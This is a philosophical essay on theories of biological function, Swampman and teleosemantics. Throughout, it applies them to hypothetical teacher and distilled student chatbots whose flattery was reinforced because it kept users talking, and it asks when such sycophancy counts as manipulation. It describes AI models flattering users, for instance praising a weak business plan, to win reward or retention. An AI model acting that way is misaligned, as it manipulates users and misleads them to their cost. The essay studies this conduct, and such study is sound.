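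Bigelow and Pargetter think that etiological theorists make the same mistake as Darwin's critics. Suppose someone says that the teacher's flattery lasted through training because its function was to keep users talking. On the etiological theory, the flattery has that function only because it lasted through training by keeping users talking, so the explanation is circular. If the function is a disposition, the explanation is as informative as saying that a vase broke because it was fragile. An etiological theorist can reply that the circularity does little harm, because the flattery still lasted by keeping users talking, and the explanation only has to drop the word "function".

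Bigelow and Pargetter also argue that the etiological theory, properly understood, leads to their own. Sweating helped animals survive by cooling them when they were hot. But suppose that another trait lasted only because it saved its bearers in a long run of flukes. They would not say that this trait had a function. They conclude that sweating owes its function to a standing propensity to help, not to its record of having helped. Since sweating had this propensity before it had saved any animal, it had its function from the start.

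The flukes show that a history without a propensity is not enough for a function. An etiological theorist could accept this and require both, so the flukes do not show that a propensity alone is enough.

### The world that began five minutes ago

Bigelow and Pargetter also argue that a trait can have a function without a history of selection or design. They imagine a world exactly like ours, except that it came into existence by chance five minutes ago. Its inhabitants have hearts that pump blood, but the hearts did not evolve and nobody designed them. On the etiological theory, these hearts have no function. Bigelow and Pargetter find this hard to accept, as do many philosophers who have since discussed Swampman, a chance duplicate of a single person.

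Mitchell replies that intuitions about imaginary worlds are poor evidence, and offers a pair of real look-alikes instead. Monarch caterpillars feed on milkweed and store a substance from it that makes the adult butterflies taste bad. Birds that try one learn to avoid its bright pattern. According to Mitchell, the Viceroy butterfly has almost the same pattern but tastes good, and birds avoid it because they mistake it for a Monarch. She argues that the Monarch's pattern has the function of warning birds and the Viceroy's has the function of deceiving them, and that we need the two species' histories to see this. Ritland and Brower's feeding experiments, published in 1991, indicate that birds find Viceroys distasteful too, but the argument would work equally well for any mimic that does taste good.

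The example of the Monarch and its mimic is relevant to manipulation because it concerns the difference between honest and dishonest influence. But it doesn't clearly show that history is needed. A bird could tell a tasty mimic from a Monarch by eating one of each. A propensity theorist can say that the Monarch's pattern now protects it by giving birds a true belief, while the mimic's protects it by giving them a false one. Mitchell concedes that a more compelling case would pair a trait that was selected for its effect with an identical trait that had merely come along with something else. She knew of no natural example similar enough. The teacher and student models come close to such a pair, because the student's flattery came along with the rest of the teacher's answers.

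### Where the theories disagree

Bigelow and Pargetter expect the propensity and etiological theories to agree about most biological traits and to disagree in two kinds of case. One is the first appearance of a useful trait. Garson's *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* mentions a mutation that makes a flour beetle resistant to a pesticide. On the propensity theory, the mutated gene has the function of protecting the beetle as soon as it gives protection, even if a bird eats the beetle the next day. On the etiological theory, the gene has no function until protecting beetles has helped it to persist.

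Bigelow and Pargetter think their verdict is usually the more natural one, but they discuss an awkward exception. Doctors listen to the sound of the heart to diagnose disease, so the sound now helps people survive. The propensity theory therefore seems to imply that the sound has the function of alerting doctors, which they admit seems wrong. They answer that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping, which hearts would make whether or not any doctor listened. They suggest that the theory might be reworded to exclude such automatic contributions, but they don't say how.

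The theories also differ on traits that used to help but no longer do. If users grew tired of praise, the teacher's flattery would keep its function under the etiological theory but lose it under the propensity theory.

### What it takes for a chatbot's habit to survive

To cover artefacts, Bigelow and Pargetter replace the propensity for survival with a propensity for selection. People do the selecting, and function depends on what they have in mind when they select, not on what the original designer planned. They need not understand every feature of what they choose. Toolmakers may copy a tool because it drives nails well, without realising that its shape balances it, and the shape still has that function. Likewise, a company may keep a chatbot because subscribers renew, without realising that they renew because it flatters them.

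Before applying this to a chatbot, we have to decide whether we mean the survival of the habit, the model or the product. If a company retires a set of weights and trains a successor on their answers, the model is gone but its flattery may survive. The product can also outlast the habit, as when a company trains the flattery out and keeps selling the chatbot under the same name. For the function of flattery, the survival of the habit seems to be what matters. A trait can help its bearer without that help affecting whether the trait is present, as the heartbeat shows.

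During training, the reward selects among habits. After release, people at the company decide whether to keep a version, retrain it or withdraw it, and their decision may depend on sales, complaints or safety tests. The deployment setting, meaning the product, instructions and users among which the model operates, plays the part of the natural habitat. In a given deployment setting, flattery has the function of keeping users talking if

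P(kept | flattery keeps users talking) > P(kept | flattery does not keep users talking)

where "kept" means that the habit is still there after the next decision. The model flatters on both sides of the inequality. The only difference is whether the flattery works.

Take the student, whose developers trained it only to imitate the teacher's answers. Suppose that its company reviews it every three months and that any replacement would answer plainly. If the flattery keeps users talking, sales are good in 70% of quarters, and if it does not, they are good in 40%. The company keeps the current version with probability 0.9 after a good quarter and 0.5 after a bad one. The two probabilities are then

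- with the effect: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78
- without the effect: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

The effect raises the habit's chance of survival by 0.12, so the student's flattery has the function of keeping users talking. It has this function even though the student's own training never rewarded keeping users talking. If the company ignored sales when it decided, the two probabilities would be equal and the flattery would not have this function.

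Bigelow and Pargetter leave open how much a trait has to improve the chances of survival. They mention that it might have to raise them above some threshold, or just raise them significantly. If the threshold were 0.8, the student's flattery would have no function even though it clearly improves its own chances of survival. A plain comparison therefore seems better.

The comparison also applies to a chatbot's counterpart of the heartbeat, the short pause before it answers. The pause comes from the time the computation takes, and any replacement would pause too. Users may take the pause for careful thought and trust the answer more, but it would survive even if it impressed no one, so impressing users is not its function.

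The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy is less straightforward. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, users' ratings favoured flattery during training, but the company then rejected the updated model. The flattery may have had a function relative to the training process but none relative to the public product. The withdrawal alone doesn't prove that it had no function relative to the public product, because a habit that is likely to be retained can still be removed by chance.

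### Habits that cannot do what they are for

Millikan's defective can opener is a problem for any theory that identifies functions with dispositions. The propensity theory allows for occasional failure, because a propensity need not succeed every time. Bigelow and Pargetter can also explain why a healthy organ keeps its function in a sick body, since it would help if the other organs were working. But the theory has trouble when the item itself is defective. Suppose a faulty update garbles the student's compliments so badly that they always drive users away. The garbled compliments have no tendency to keep users, so on the propensity theory keeping users is not their function, and they are not failing at anything. This conflicts with the natural description, which is that the flattery is failing to do what it is for.

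The best reply is that functions belong to types of trait. Nanay (2010) reports in *A Modal Theory of Function* that Godfrey-Smith noticed Bigelow and Pargetter wavering between individual traits and types, and argued that only the version about types is plausible. If flattery in chatbots of this sort generally helps to keep users, the garbled compliments have that function too, as defective members of the type. *Teleological Functions* (2021) defends a related account, in which functions are contributions to goals. This account requires no history of selection, allows for malfunction and covers both organisms and artefacts.

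This reply works as long as most members of the type are functioning properly. Garson points out that if everyone's heart stopped pumping at once, pumping would no longer be typical of hearts, yet all of them would be malfunctioning. A company can create the same situation by sending the faulty update to every running copy of its chatbot. Boorse, who also defines functions by what is typical, avoids the problem by counting what was typical over a long period, but this makes function depend on history again.

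A propensity theorist could instead accept that the flattery has lost its function. That is a real problem in biology, but perhaps a small one in judging manipulation, since compliments that repel everybody no longer keep anybody talking. Historical theories may not do better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) explains, Paul Davies argues that these theories classify traits by function, so a trait that cannot perform the function falls outside the type and cannot malfunction either. One answer to Davies is to classify traits partly by structure, and a propensity theorist could give the same answer.

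### Two questions about the same trait

Mitchell's main objection is that the propensity theory answers a different question from the one etiological theories were meant to answer. In many primate species, males are larger than females. Darwin thought that size helped males compete for mates, while a later hypothesis was that the size difference allowed the sexes to eat different foods. A comparison of species supported Darwin, because the difference appeared where males compete for several females. On the etiological theory, the function of large size explains why males are large, whereas on the propensity theory it explains why a large male has more offspring than a small one. Mitchell thinks that biologists need both explanations.

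Bigelow and Pargetter could reply that propensities also explain why a trait is present, if we include the propensities it had in the past. Large size already improved a male's chances when it first appeared, and it spread for that reason, so a function it had long ago helps explain its presence today. This seems right, but the explanation relies on earlier propensities and their results. The trait's present propensity explains only what is likely to happen next.

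The objection matters for manipulation because Pepp and her colleagues require that a tendency to bypass people's reason partly explain why the behaviour is present. When the student is released, its flattery may already be likely to survive because it works on users, but the effect on the student's own users cannot yet explain why it flatters. Once the company has kept the student for another quarter because of good sales, that effect partly explains why the flattery is still there. By then, however, the habit has a history of selection, and an etiological theorist may grant it a function too.

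### Choosing the habitat

Fur that keeps a polar bear alive on the ice might be useless or harmful elsewhere, so a propensity theorist has to specify which environment counts. Bigelow and Pargetter choose the creature's natural habitat, and accept that this is vague. They add that after a sudden change, the old habitat remains the natural one for a while. Garson asks what could make this true, unless the natural habitat is roughly the environment in which the species recently thrived. In that case the theory depends on history, and nothing in the five-minute-old world has a function. The flour beetle's new gene can still have a function immediately, but only because flour beetles have existed long enough to have a natural habitat.

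Millikan had already argued that "normal conditions" cannot simply mean average ones. If someone threw every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, where Amos's main disposition would be to explode. Normal conditions cannot be the best possible ones either, since for Amos those would include a world without cats. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) presents a similar difficulty for theories that explain mental representation by dispositions. Dispositions that depend on actual circumstances are gained and lost too easily, but if they depend on standard circumstances, history probably determines which circumstances are standard. The same difficulty would apply to the student's flattery, which keeps nobody talking during a network failure but surely does not lose its function then.

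A good solution is to stop looking for a single natural habitat. Walsh (1996), in *Fitness and Function*, argues that a trait has a function only relative to a selective regime, meaning the surroundings that affect the fitness of its bearers. This is easier to apply to chatbots than to mice, because a company, even one in the five-minute-old world, can describe its product, its users and how it decides which versions to keep without mentioning how any of them came about.

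A drawback is that flattery then has a function only relative to a setting, because one model may operate in two settings that favour different habits. A company under investigation would also like to choose the setting, and could abuse that choice. An auditor could insist on the setting in which people actually use the chatbot, observed for long enough that a network failure makes no difference. This uses a little of the recent past, but only as evidence of how the product normally operates.

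### Nanay's modal theory

Nanay's theory also doesn't depend on history, but it assigns functions to individual traits instead of types of trait. On his modal theory, a trait has the function of doing F if doing F would contribute to the organism's fitness, including the reproduction of its relatives. This holds if some possible situation in which the trait does F and contributes to fitness is closer to reality than any in which it does F without contributing. A stopped heart has the function of pumping because pumping would contribute to fitness. The garbled compliments could likewise have the function of keeping users, even if every copy of the chatbot were defective.

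For artefacts, Nanay replaces fitness with the user's goals. The Slinky was designed as a spring for a device on battleships, but its function now is to walk down stairs. A chatbot, however, has users with different goals, so the function of its flattery depends on whose goals we consider. The company uses the student to earn money, and keeping people talking would serve that goal. A woman who asks the student about her business plan wants to know whether it will work, and keeping her talking may not help her.

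Garson repeats Neander and Rosenberg's objection that the modal theory implies lactose intolerance is a dysfunction in most Pacific Islanders, although biologists do not regard it as one. Nanay holds that which possibilities count as close to reality depends on what we are trying to explain, but Garson doubts that this helps. Under the modal theory, a model's habits could similarly acquire functions that they have never performed and that nobody gave them, merely because performing them would be useful.

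### The first flattering answer

The difference between history and present tendency is clearest in the teacher's first flattering answer, given before any reward. That answer had no function on the etiological theory if nothing earlier had selected for flattery.

On the propensity theory, whether the teacher's tendency to flatter had a function depends on what the reward was going to favour. In the earlier calculation, one training step would raise the probability of flattery from 0.2 to 0.28. This was true before the first reward arrived, because the developers had already chosen what to reward and praise kept users talking. Relative to training, the tendency therefore had its function from the beginning, and would have had it even if a power cut had ended training a minute later. If plain answers had received just as much reward, the tendency would have had no such function.

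If manipulation requires a function, the propensity theory implies that the first user a model complimented may have been manipulated just as much as the ten-thousandth. On the etiological theory, the first compliment was an accident, while later users who read the same words may have been manipulated. Garson accepts this kind of result, since he regards the benefits of a brand-new trait as lucky accidents. The propensity theory's verdict is more plausible here because the developers had already set up a reward that favoured flattery. But suppose a model flatters someone for the first time, and nobody will train it further, sell it or choose to keep it. The flattery then has no function on either theory, however well it works on that person.

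## Swampman and the replies to it

Philosophers who ask whether functions need a history usually discuss Swampman, a creature Davidson (1987) imagines in *Knowing One's Own Mind*. Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

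Davidson still thinks there is a difference. Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. Davidson's word "house" got its meaning from the circumstances in which he learned it, and Swampman has never learned a word. Davidson therefore cannot see how Swampman could mean anything by his sounds, or have any thoughts. But he adds in a footnote that Swampman "simply needs time" to build up a history with the things around him.

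Davidson was writing about self-knowledge, not function. He wanted to show that thoughts can depend on a person's past and still be states of that person's body, and he compared them to sunburn. Two people's skin can be in the same condition even though only one of them has sunburn, because the sun burned only one. He called the condition itself, whatever its cause, "sunnishburn". A doctor who sees only the skin can diagnose sunnishburn but not sunburn. Similarly, if whether a chatbot's behavior counts as manipulation depends on the chatbot's history, an auditor who reads only its transcripts can identify the behavior but can't establish that it is manipulation.

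### How the story became an objection

Millikan had told almost the same story in 1984. If molecules in random motion happened to form your exact double, she wrote, the double would have no beliefs or hopes, because it would have the wrong evolutionary history. In *On Swampkinds*, she explains that Davidson was concerned with Swampman's lack of learning, while she was concerned with his lack of ancestors. Both used the story to illustrate why history matters. Their critics also used it, but rejected the conclusion that the double would have no beliefs.

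The objection is aimed at teleological theories of mental content, or teleosemantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories use functions to explain why a thought is about one thing and not another, and most of their defenders hold that functions come from past selection. Swampman and his parts were never selected, so on this version of the theory they have no functions, and nothing in his brain represents anything. Yet he seems to see the water he is standing in and to want to reach the dry bank, so critics conclude that the theory is wrong.

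However, the objection doesn't show which of the theory's two parts is wrong. Someone could accept that Swampman sees the water but keep the etiological theory of function by denying that seeing depends on functions. Millikan accepts both parts and their consequences. She says that if Swampman's brain makes good cannibal soup, then making soup is as much its function as thinking is.

For chatbots, the directly relevant intuition is about Swampman's heart rather than his thoughts, because accounts of manipulation like Klenk's or Artiga and Paternotte's require a function but not a mind. Many people would say that his heart is for pumping blood. That claim seems less certain than the claim that he sees the water, because everything we can observe about the heart stays the same whether or not we call pumping its function.

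### An implant that nobody made

In 1997 David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson moved the argument from what we would say about Swampman to what we would care about. Papineau presents a simplified version of their example in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*. Future surgeons use silicon implants to treat people who can no longer form certain beliefs. It would be absurd for a patient whose implant works perfectly to complain that natural selection had not produced it.

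A defender of the historical account can reply that the implant does have a history of a sort, since a technician designed it and the technician's own mind is a product of selection. So Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson changed the example. Overnight, stray molecules in the laboratory form an exact replica of the implant, and the surgeon uses the replica by mistake. If the truth came out, the patient would still have nothing to complain about, because the patient wanted the ability to form beliefs and the replica restored it.

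Papineau describes a harsher version that he heard from a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, who asked whether it would be all right to kill swamp people and eat them. Papineau first answered that they might be conscious even without beliefs or desires, which would be reason enough not to kill them. Sundt-Ohlsen replied that most people think it acceptable to kill a conscious animal painlessly if it cannot make plans. On the historical theory, swamp people cannot make plans either, so they would be in the same position as cows. Papineau agreed that this was the wrong result.

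These examples are more troubling than the original because they concern how we should treat someone. A theorist can tell us to revise our opinion about whether Swampman has beliefs, much as biologists told people to stop calling whales fish, but it is much harder to accept that eating him is permissible.

### Kinds held together by copying

One group of replies denies that Swampman is the kind of thing the theory is about. Karen Neander pointed out that biologists define a species by descent, so Swampman is not a human being, however human he looks. Millikan agrees but thinks the reply needs more support, because otherwise the dispute might be merely verbal. She recalls William James's story of campers who argued over whether a man who circled a tree had "gone round" a squirrel that kept the trunk between them. The answer depended only on which of two meanings they gave the phrase.

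Millikan introduces real kinds to show that the dispute is about more than a word. The members of a real kind are alike for a reason, so we can learn about all of them by studying a few. Samples of gold are alike because of their inner structure. Frogs are alike because they descend from common ancestors and selection keeps removing harmful mutations, so a student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general. Swampman is like Davidson because they have the same inner structure, and Davidson is like the rest of us because of our common descent. But no real kind contains both Swampman and the rest of us, except the kind that contains every physical object.

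An obvious objection is that we could still predict much about Swampman from what we know about people. Humans salivate at the sight of food, so Davidson probably does, and so Swampman probably does too. Millikan accepts the inference but denies that it makes Swampman part of human psychology, because his reflexes have no causal connection to those of people in general. We can predict them only because he is stipulated to match one particular person, Davidson.

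This seems right about the science of human beings, but it doesn't settle what we should say about functions. Birds' wings and insects' wings do not descend from a common winged ancestor, yet both are for flying. An etiological theorist will answer that selection shaped both for flight. It did, but this answer assumes that functions come from selection, which Swampman's defenders deny.

Millikan also argues that present dispositions could not replace history. Swampman might tend to have a certain thought when Davidson's wife is near, but he would also have it near a convincing double, and he might not have it if she wore a disguise or he lost his glasses. To conclude from this tendency that the thought is about her, we have to say which circumstances are normal, and Swampman has no past from which to determine them.

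Naming the setting explicitly helped the propensity theory with natural habitats, but it is less useful for thoughts. We would have to know what Swampman was thinking about before we could say which settings were suitable for thinking about it. Flattery does not raise this problem, because we can describe a chatbot's setting without first deciding what the flattery is for.

### Why a merely possible case may not matter

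Papineau once argued that a powerful theory could overrule our intuitions about Swampman. In his 2001 article on the chance-made implant, he argues instead that these intuitions do not conflict with teleosemantics. He takes teleosemantics to be a scientific discovery, like the discovery that water is H₂O. We begin with a role, such as being a clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid, and scientists find out what fills it. In the actual world, H₂O fills the role of water, and states with a history of selection fill the roles of belief and desire.

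If Swampman existed, we would care about him because his states filled the roles of belief and desire. According to Papineau, this is no evidence about what fills those roles in us. Similarly, someone dying of thirst in an alien desert would gladly drink a liquid other than water if it were just as clear, tasteless and drinkable, and this would be no objection to chemistry's account of water. Teleosemantics has to deny that Swampman would have beliefs only if "belief" refers, even in talk about imaginary situations, to whatever fills the belief role in the actual world.

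An etiological theorist can use the same argument about functions, since Millikan presents her definition as theoretical, like the chemist's definition of water. Even if Swampman's heart would have the function of pumping blood, the functions of actual hearts could still consist in their history.

But the argument raises a problem when applied to manipulation. Papineau avoids the conclusion that we may eat swamp people by saying that our moral concern follows the role rather than what fills it. If our concern about manipulation also follows the role, then we object to how a flattering chatbot affects people now. The etiological theory could therefore be a correct account of function and still not determine when we should object.

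As Papineau acknowledges, the argument also depends on Swampman being imaginary. Chemists can treat a few odd molecules, such as heavy water, as exceptions if this keeps the theory simple. But if much of the clear, drinkable liquid on Earth had been something other than H₂O, water would not have turned out to be H₂O. Likewise, if many swamp people actually existed, it would be false that states with a history of selection fill the roles of belief and desire. Papineau's defence therefore allows that actual cases could refute the historical theory.

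### Why the features go together

Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that the comparison with water fails. The structure of H₂O explains why water boils and flows as it does, but a history of selection cannot explain what a brain does now, since Swampman's brain does the same without one. Water is also the liquid that covers 71% of the Earth, but nobody thinks that this makes it water. Similarly, even if the states with the right history also fill the role, that isn't enough to show that their history makes them the states they are.

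Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, answers that the nature of a kind has to explain why the same features keep occurring together, not how each member comes to have them. Every copy of *Moby-Dick* begins with the same word and continues with the same sentences because all the copies derive from one original. Similar selection pressures explain why sharp senses and the ability to swoop go together in swallows, bats and dragonflies, which have no common ancestor that hunted insects in the air.

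Papineau compares representation to hunting insects in the air, since each involves a set of abilities that evolved together many times. Animals that represent their surroundings can typically recognise the same thing under different conditions, as a monkey recognises a leopard from several angles, and they adjust their responses through learning. These abilities evolved together each time because selection favoured animals that fitted their behaviour to their circumstances. Papineau concludes that representation consists in having such a history. His earlier article was neutral about Swampman, but he now says that Swampman would definitely not represent anything.

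Schulte's objection seems to assume too narrow a view of what the nature of a kind has to explain. But actual cases could still undermine the new argument. If many things had the whole cluster of features without the history, the history could not explain the cluster. Papineau repeats that many real swamp creatures would have undermined the theory.

The argument could also apply to flattering chatbots. Suppose many chatbots praise weak business plans, agree with whatever the user says about politics, and become warmer when the user is about to leave. If all of them had been trained with rewards for long conversations, that training would explain why the three habits go together. If some had instead learned the habits from other chatbots' answers, the explanation would have to include both the training and the copying, as it does for *Moby-Dick*.

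### Two laboratories

*What really lives in the swamp?* (Richmond 2025) challenges the appeal to kinds in a different way. Richmond accepts that we can't learn what representation is by treating Swampman as an example of it, but he thinks Swampman can still show which facts scientists' explanations rely on. Researchers who study how frogs and toads hunt similarly use cardboard cut-outs in place of prey. It doesn't matter that cardboard is not a kind of insect, because the purpose is to find out which features of an insect the animal responds to. If removing a feature makes no difference, the animal was not relying on it.

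Richmond removes history in the same way, by imagining two laboratories. One receives Davidson and the other receives Swampman, and neither knows which it has. Both study how their subject remembers, navigates and recognises objects. Richmond sees no reason why the second laboratory would do any worse, and concludes that explanations in terms of representation do not rely on past selection. He limits this conclusion to explanations of how a brain performs its tasks, and grants that history matters for explaining how the brain came to be organised as it is.

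That restriction matters for functions. Suppose one auditor receives the teacher and a second receives a chance-made duplicate of it, and neither knows which she has. Both could find out equally well which users the flattery affects, how long it keeps them and what it makes them believe. But if the second auditor said the flattery was there because training had rewarded it for keeping users, she would be wrong. Pepp and her colleagues' account of manipulation depends on such explanations of why a behaviour is there. Richmond's experiment therefore makes history look unnecessary for explaining how flattery works, but not for explaining why it is there.

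History can also be useful evidence about the present. Papineau compares it to knowing that someone's spinning wheel began as a bicycle. A person who already knew everything the machine could do would learn nothing from this, but anyone else could use it to explain the machine's quirks. Similarly, an auditor who learns that a chatbot flatters users because it was rewarded for long conversations has reason to test what it says to users who are trying to end one.

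### Functions that come with time

Some theorists hold that Swampman has no functions at first but can acquire them later. Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, defends the view that beliefs are warranted when they come from properly functioning mental processes. Swampman is the standard objection to this view, and Graham replies that functions can have sources other than evolution and design. On Garson's generalised theory, Swampman's behaviours and neural connections acquire functions as soon as learning or neural selection favours some of them over others.

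The other source that Graham discusses is organisation. Living things maintain themselves. The heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the living body nourishes and repairs the heart. On the organisational theory, a trait T of a system S has the function F if

1. S is a self-organising system with different parts,
2. T has done F in S,
3. by doing F, T has helped S to maintain itself, and
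4. T is still there at least partly for that reason.

Swampman's heart meets these conditions once it has been pumping for a while. Graham counts the theory as etiological because it still bases function on the past, though on earlier stages of the same individual instead of on ancestors. The theory also does not require competition, so the heart would have its function even if no other kind of heart had ever existed.

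*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor, 1998) proposes a similar compromise for thoughts. Swampman's states come to have content, but only because they persist for the right sort of causal reason. All these proposals agree with Davidson's footnote that Swampman needs time.

At the first moment, then, Swampman has no functions. Graham thinks this is acceptable, since even Swampman's beliefs are false or unfounded at that point. His apparent memories of his own life are false, and he has not reasoned his way to any of his opinions. If he believes there is a red ball in front of him, light from the ball has not yet reached his eyes. Richmond replies to theorists who rely on such recent selection that we can send Swampman to the laboratory sooner, and that if a few minutes of history are enough, it is unclear what millions of years of evolution contributed.

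The organisational theory could in principle apply to machines, and Graham mentions an android and the population of South Korea as possible cases. A chatbot with fixed weights is a poor candidate by itself, because nothing it says helps to preserve or repair its weights. The company that runs it is a better candidate. If flattery keeps subscribers, and their fees pay for the servers that run the chatbot, then the flattery helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains the flattery. Flattery would then have the function of helping to maintain that system, even if the company had never considered an alternative. It is debatable whether a company is a self-organising system in the required sense, but if a society can be one, it is hard to see why a company could not.

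The delay matters more for a chatbot than for Swampman. His heart completes its first cycle in about a second, so hardly anything can happen before it acquires a function. A chatbot may talk to millions of people before the first subscription is due for renewal.

### The swamp chatbot

Suppose a faulty disk fills with random bits that, by coincidence, match the teacher's weights. A technician mistakes the file for the teacher and puts it online. This swamp chatbot tells a woman that her business plan is brilliant, just as the teacher would have, and she invests her savings in the plan.

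The table below shows the verdict under each theory, leaving aside any function that the company's purposes might confer. The last column covers a case in which, a year later, the company has kept the swamp chatbot instead of a plainer rival because its flattery kept users talking.

| Theory | At the first answer | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Etiological, requiring reproduction | No function | No function, unless the company has also copied it for this reason |
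| Generalised selection | No function | Keeping users talking |
| Organisational | No function | Keeping users talking, if the company is a self-maintaining system |
| Propensity | Keeping users talking, if this already makes the company likelier to keep it | The same |
| Nanay's modal theory | Keeping users talking, if this would serve the company's goals | The same |

The woman has lost as much as she would have lost to the teacher, and like the patient with the implant, she might not care where the file came from. But this alone does not show that the swamp chatbot manipulated her, since an adviser's honest mistake would have cost her just as much. It would be stronger evidence of manipulation if she blamed the chatbot in a way she would not blame an adviser for such a mistake.

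The chatbot's weights arose by chance, but given those weights, it reliably flatters users. It would also have praised her novel, her singing and her second business plan, and it will praise the next user too. This makes the etiological verdict harder to accept than it would be if the answer were a single event, like a cloud of gas that happens to spell out "brilliant". Defenders of present tendencies can reasonably say that this reliability distinguishes flattery from an accident. Etiological theorists can answer that many harmful things happen reliably, and that reliability does not show what anything is for.

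### Whether AI supplies actual cases

Papineau's defence holds only while swamp creatures remain imaginary, so it matters whether anything like the swamp chatbot exists. A swamp chatbot is more feasible than Swampman in one respect. Millikan reports biologists' complaint that large molecules such as haemoglobin do not form when their ingredients merely collide, because they need long chains of reactions in the right order. A file of weights needs no such sequence, since a random process can produce any string of bits.

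The obstacle is the number of possible strings. Take a tiny network with only 1,000 weights of 16 bits each. If every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability that a random file matches it is

(1/2)^(1,000 × 16) = 2^−16000

which is less than 1 in 10^4816. A computer that had tried a billion files every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27. Language models have billions of weights, so the probability for them is incomparably smaller still. A random file would not have to match the teacher exactly in order to flatter people, but almost all random files would produce gibberish. True swamp models therefore do not occur.

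Demski, in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, thinks a theory meant for AI safety could safely deny that Swampman has thoughts. Demski separates two meanings of "optimised". A thing may be optimised because some process shaped it, as gradient descent shapes a language model, or because it has the structure we would expect if something had shaped it for a purpose. Swampman is optimised only in the second sense. Demski doesn't choose between the two, but notes that anyone who chooses the second must accept that "1+1=2" means something even when drifting particles spell it by accident.

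Demski also half-seriously suggests that Swampman does have an optimiser, namely the philosopher who picked him out from all the heaps of molecules lightning might have produced. Similarly, if engineers actually searched for a swamp chatbot by generating random models and keeping the first one that held users' attention, they would have selected it for that effect, and an etiological theorist could grant it a function.

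Unlike Swampman, weight copies and distilled students are common. Like him, they may behave as an earlier system does without any training of their own that rewarded the behaviour. But Swampman's resemblance to Davidson is a coincidence, whereas these models have ancestors whose traits partly explain their own. If Davidson had been rude to his friends, the lightning would still have produced the same polite Swampman. If a teacher model had given blunt answers, a copy of it would have been blunt, and so would a student that learned from its answers.

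Whether a copied or distilled model threatens a historical theory of manipulation depends on whether its causal link to its ancestor carries the ancestor's function or only its behaviour. If a function can pass from the teacher to its copies and students, they have the required history and are no more a problem for the theory than a child's heart is. If only the behaviour passes, as someone might infer from Butlin's denial that imitating a reinforcement learner makes a system an agent, then many actual systems influence people just as the teacher does but lack the function. By Papineau's own standard, a defender of the theory cannot dismiss cases like these as merely possible.

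## Exact copies of a model's weights

Copying a file of weights is the simplest way a function might pass from one model to another. Suppose the company that trained the teacher model copies its weights to a second data centre and later licenses another copy to a firm that makes programming tools. All three files contain the same numbers, so given the same input, the three models assign the same or nearly the same probability to every possible next word.

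Exact copies can still give different answers. Chatbots usually pick each word at random according to these probabilities, so a single copy may answer the same question in two ways. Computers also round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order. A computer that kept only three digits would get 100 if it added 0.4 to 100 twice, but 101 if it added the two 0.4s together first. Different chips add in different orders, and when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. These variations change the wording of particular answers, but they hardly affect how often a copy flatters people.

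A copy's surroundings can have a much larger effect on this. The licensee may give its copy standing instructions, connect it to software that runs code, and offer it to programmers instead of people who want company. It may also train the copy further, after which the copy is no longer exact.

### Inheriting a function without ever running

In *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, Matthen regards copying as the central insight of Millikan's approach to functions. *Meaning naturalised* (2019), a course handout on Millikan's theory, lists three conditions for reproduction: the two items must share properties, a law must explain why they share them, and the later item's properties must depend causally on the earlier one's. A copy of a model's weights meets these conditions better than a foal does as a reproduction of its parents. The copy has the same numbers as the original, the copying software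 reliably makes them the same, and if the original's numbers had been different, the copy's would have been different in the same way.

The copy's flattery therefore has the function of keeping users talking from the moment the copy exists, even if nobody ever runs it. On Millikan's theory, a copied item can keep its function while failing to perform it, and *Biofunctions* describes two ways this can happen. The item may be malformed, like a deaf ear or a mispronounced word, or it may lack the conditions that helped its ancestors succeed. A damaged file that produces garbled compliments fails in the first way, and an intact copy on a server that no user can reach fails in the second.

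But copying alone does not create functions, because the theory also requires selection. If the teacher misspells "accommodate" and the company makes ten thousand copies of it, every copy will misspell the word too. The misspelling still has no function unless it once earned a reward or gave somebody a reason to choose these weights.

Millikan thinks most biological traits have a series of functions, each helping to bring about the next, so a copy may inherit more than one. The teacher's flattery pleased users, which kept them talking, and long conversations raised the reward. A copy that has left training receives no rewards, so its flattery can no longer perform the last of these functions, but it can still please users and keep them talking.

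### Whether the numbers make the history irrelevant

Matthen discusses a difficulty about inherited traits. A tiger called Benji has stripes because his parents had them, but his genes are a more direct cause. If someone had implanted the same genes in him, he would have had stripes whatever his parents looked like. Similarly, a copied model flatters because of its weights, wherever they came from.

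The philosopher Elliott Sober adds that selection explains why most tigers have stripes, but arguably not why an individual tiger, Benji, has them. The deaths of tigers without stripes did not give Benji his. If the same is true of models, the teacher's rewards do not explain why any particular copy produces flattery.

Sober's point is much weaker for the teacher than for tigers. Training by reward changed a single network, which at first flattered in a fifth of its answers and came to do so far more often, rather than eliminating plain-spoken networks and leaving a flattering one. Without the rewards, the network and all its copies would have flattered less. The weights are still the more direct cause of the flattery, but Matthen accepts that a trait can be explained both by an organism's present structure and by the history of how the trait came about. An etiological theory needs only the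 historical explanation.

### The file, the running system and the habit

So far, this report has said that the copy inherits the function, but "the copy" could mean the stored file, the running system or the habit of flattering users. The stored file produces no flattery unless a company runs it. The running system may last only a day, but the habit continues in the next system the company starts from the same file.

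The function seems to belong to the habit of flattery. Millikan attributes functions to instinctive behaviours, which help spread the genes responsible for them. Here the weights correspond to the genes and the flattery to the behaviour. A licensee can suppress the habit by instructing its copy never to praise anyone, but the flattery returns when the instruction is removed.

A company may start a thousand systems from one master file. According to *Meaning naturalised*, mass-produced items are copies of a prototype, not of one another. The systems likewise get their shared function from the master file, and deleting one does not affect the rest.

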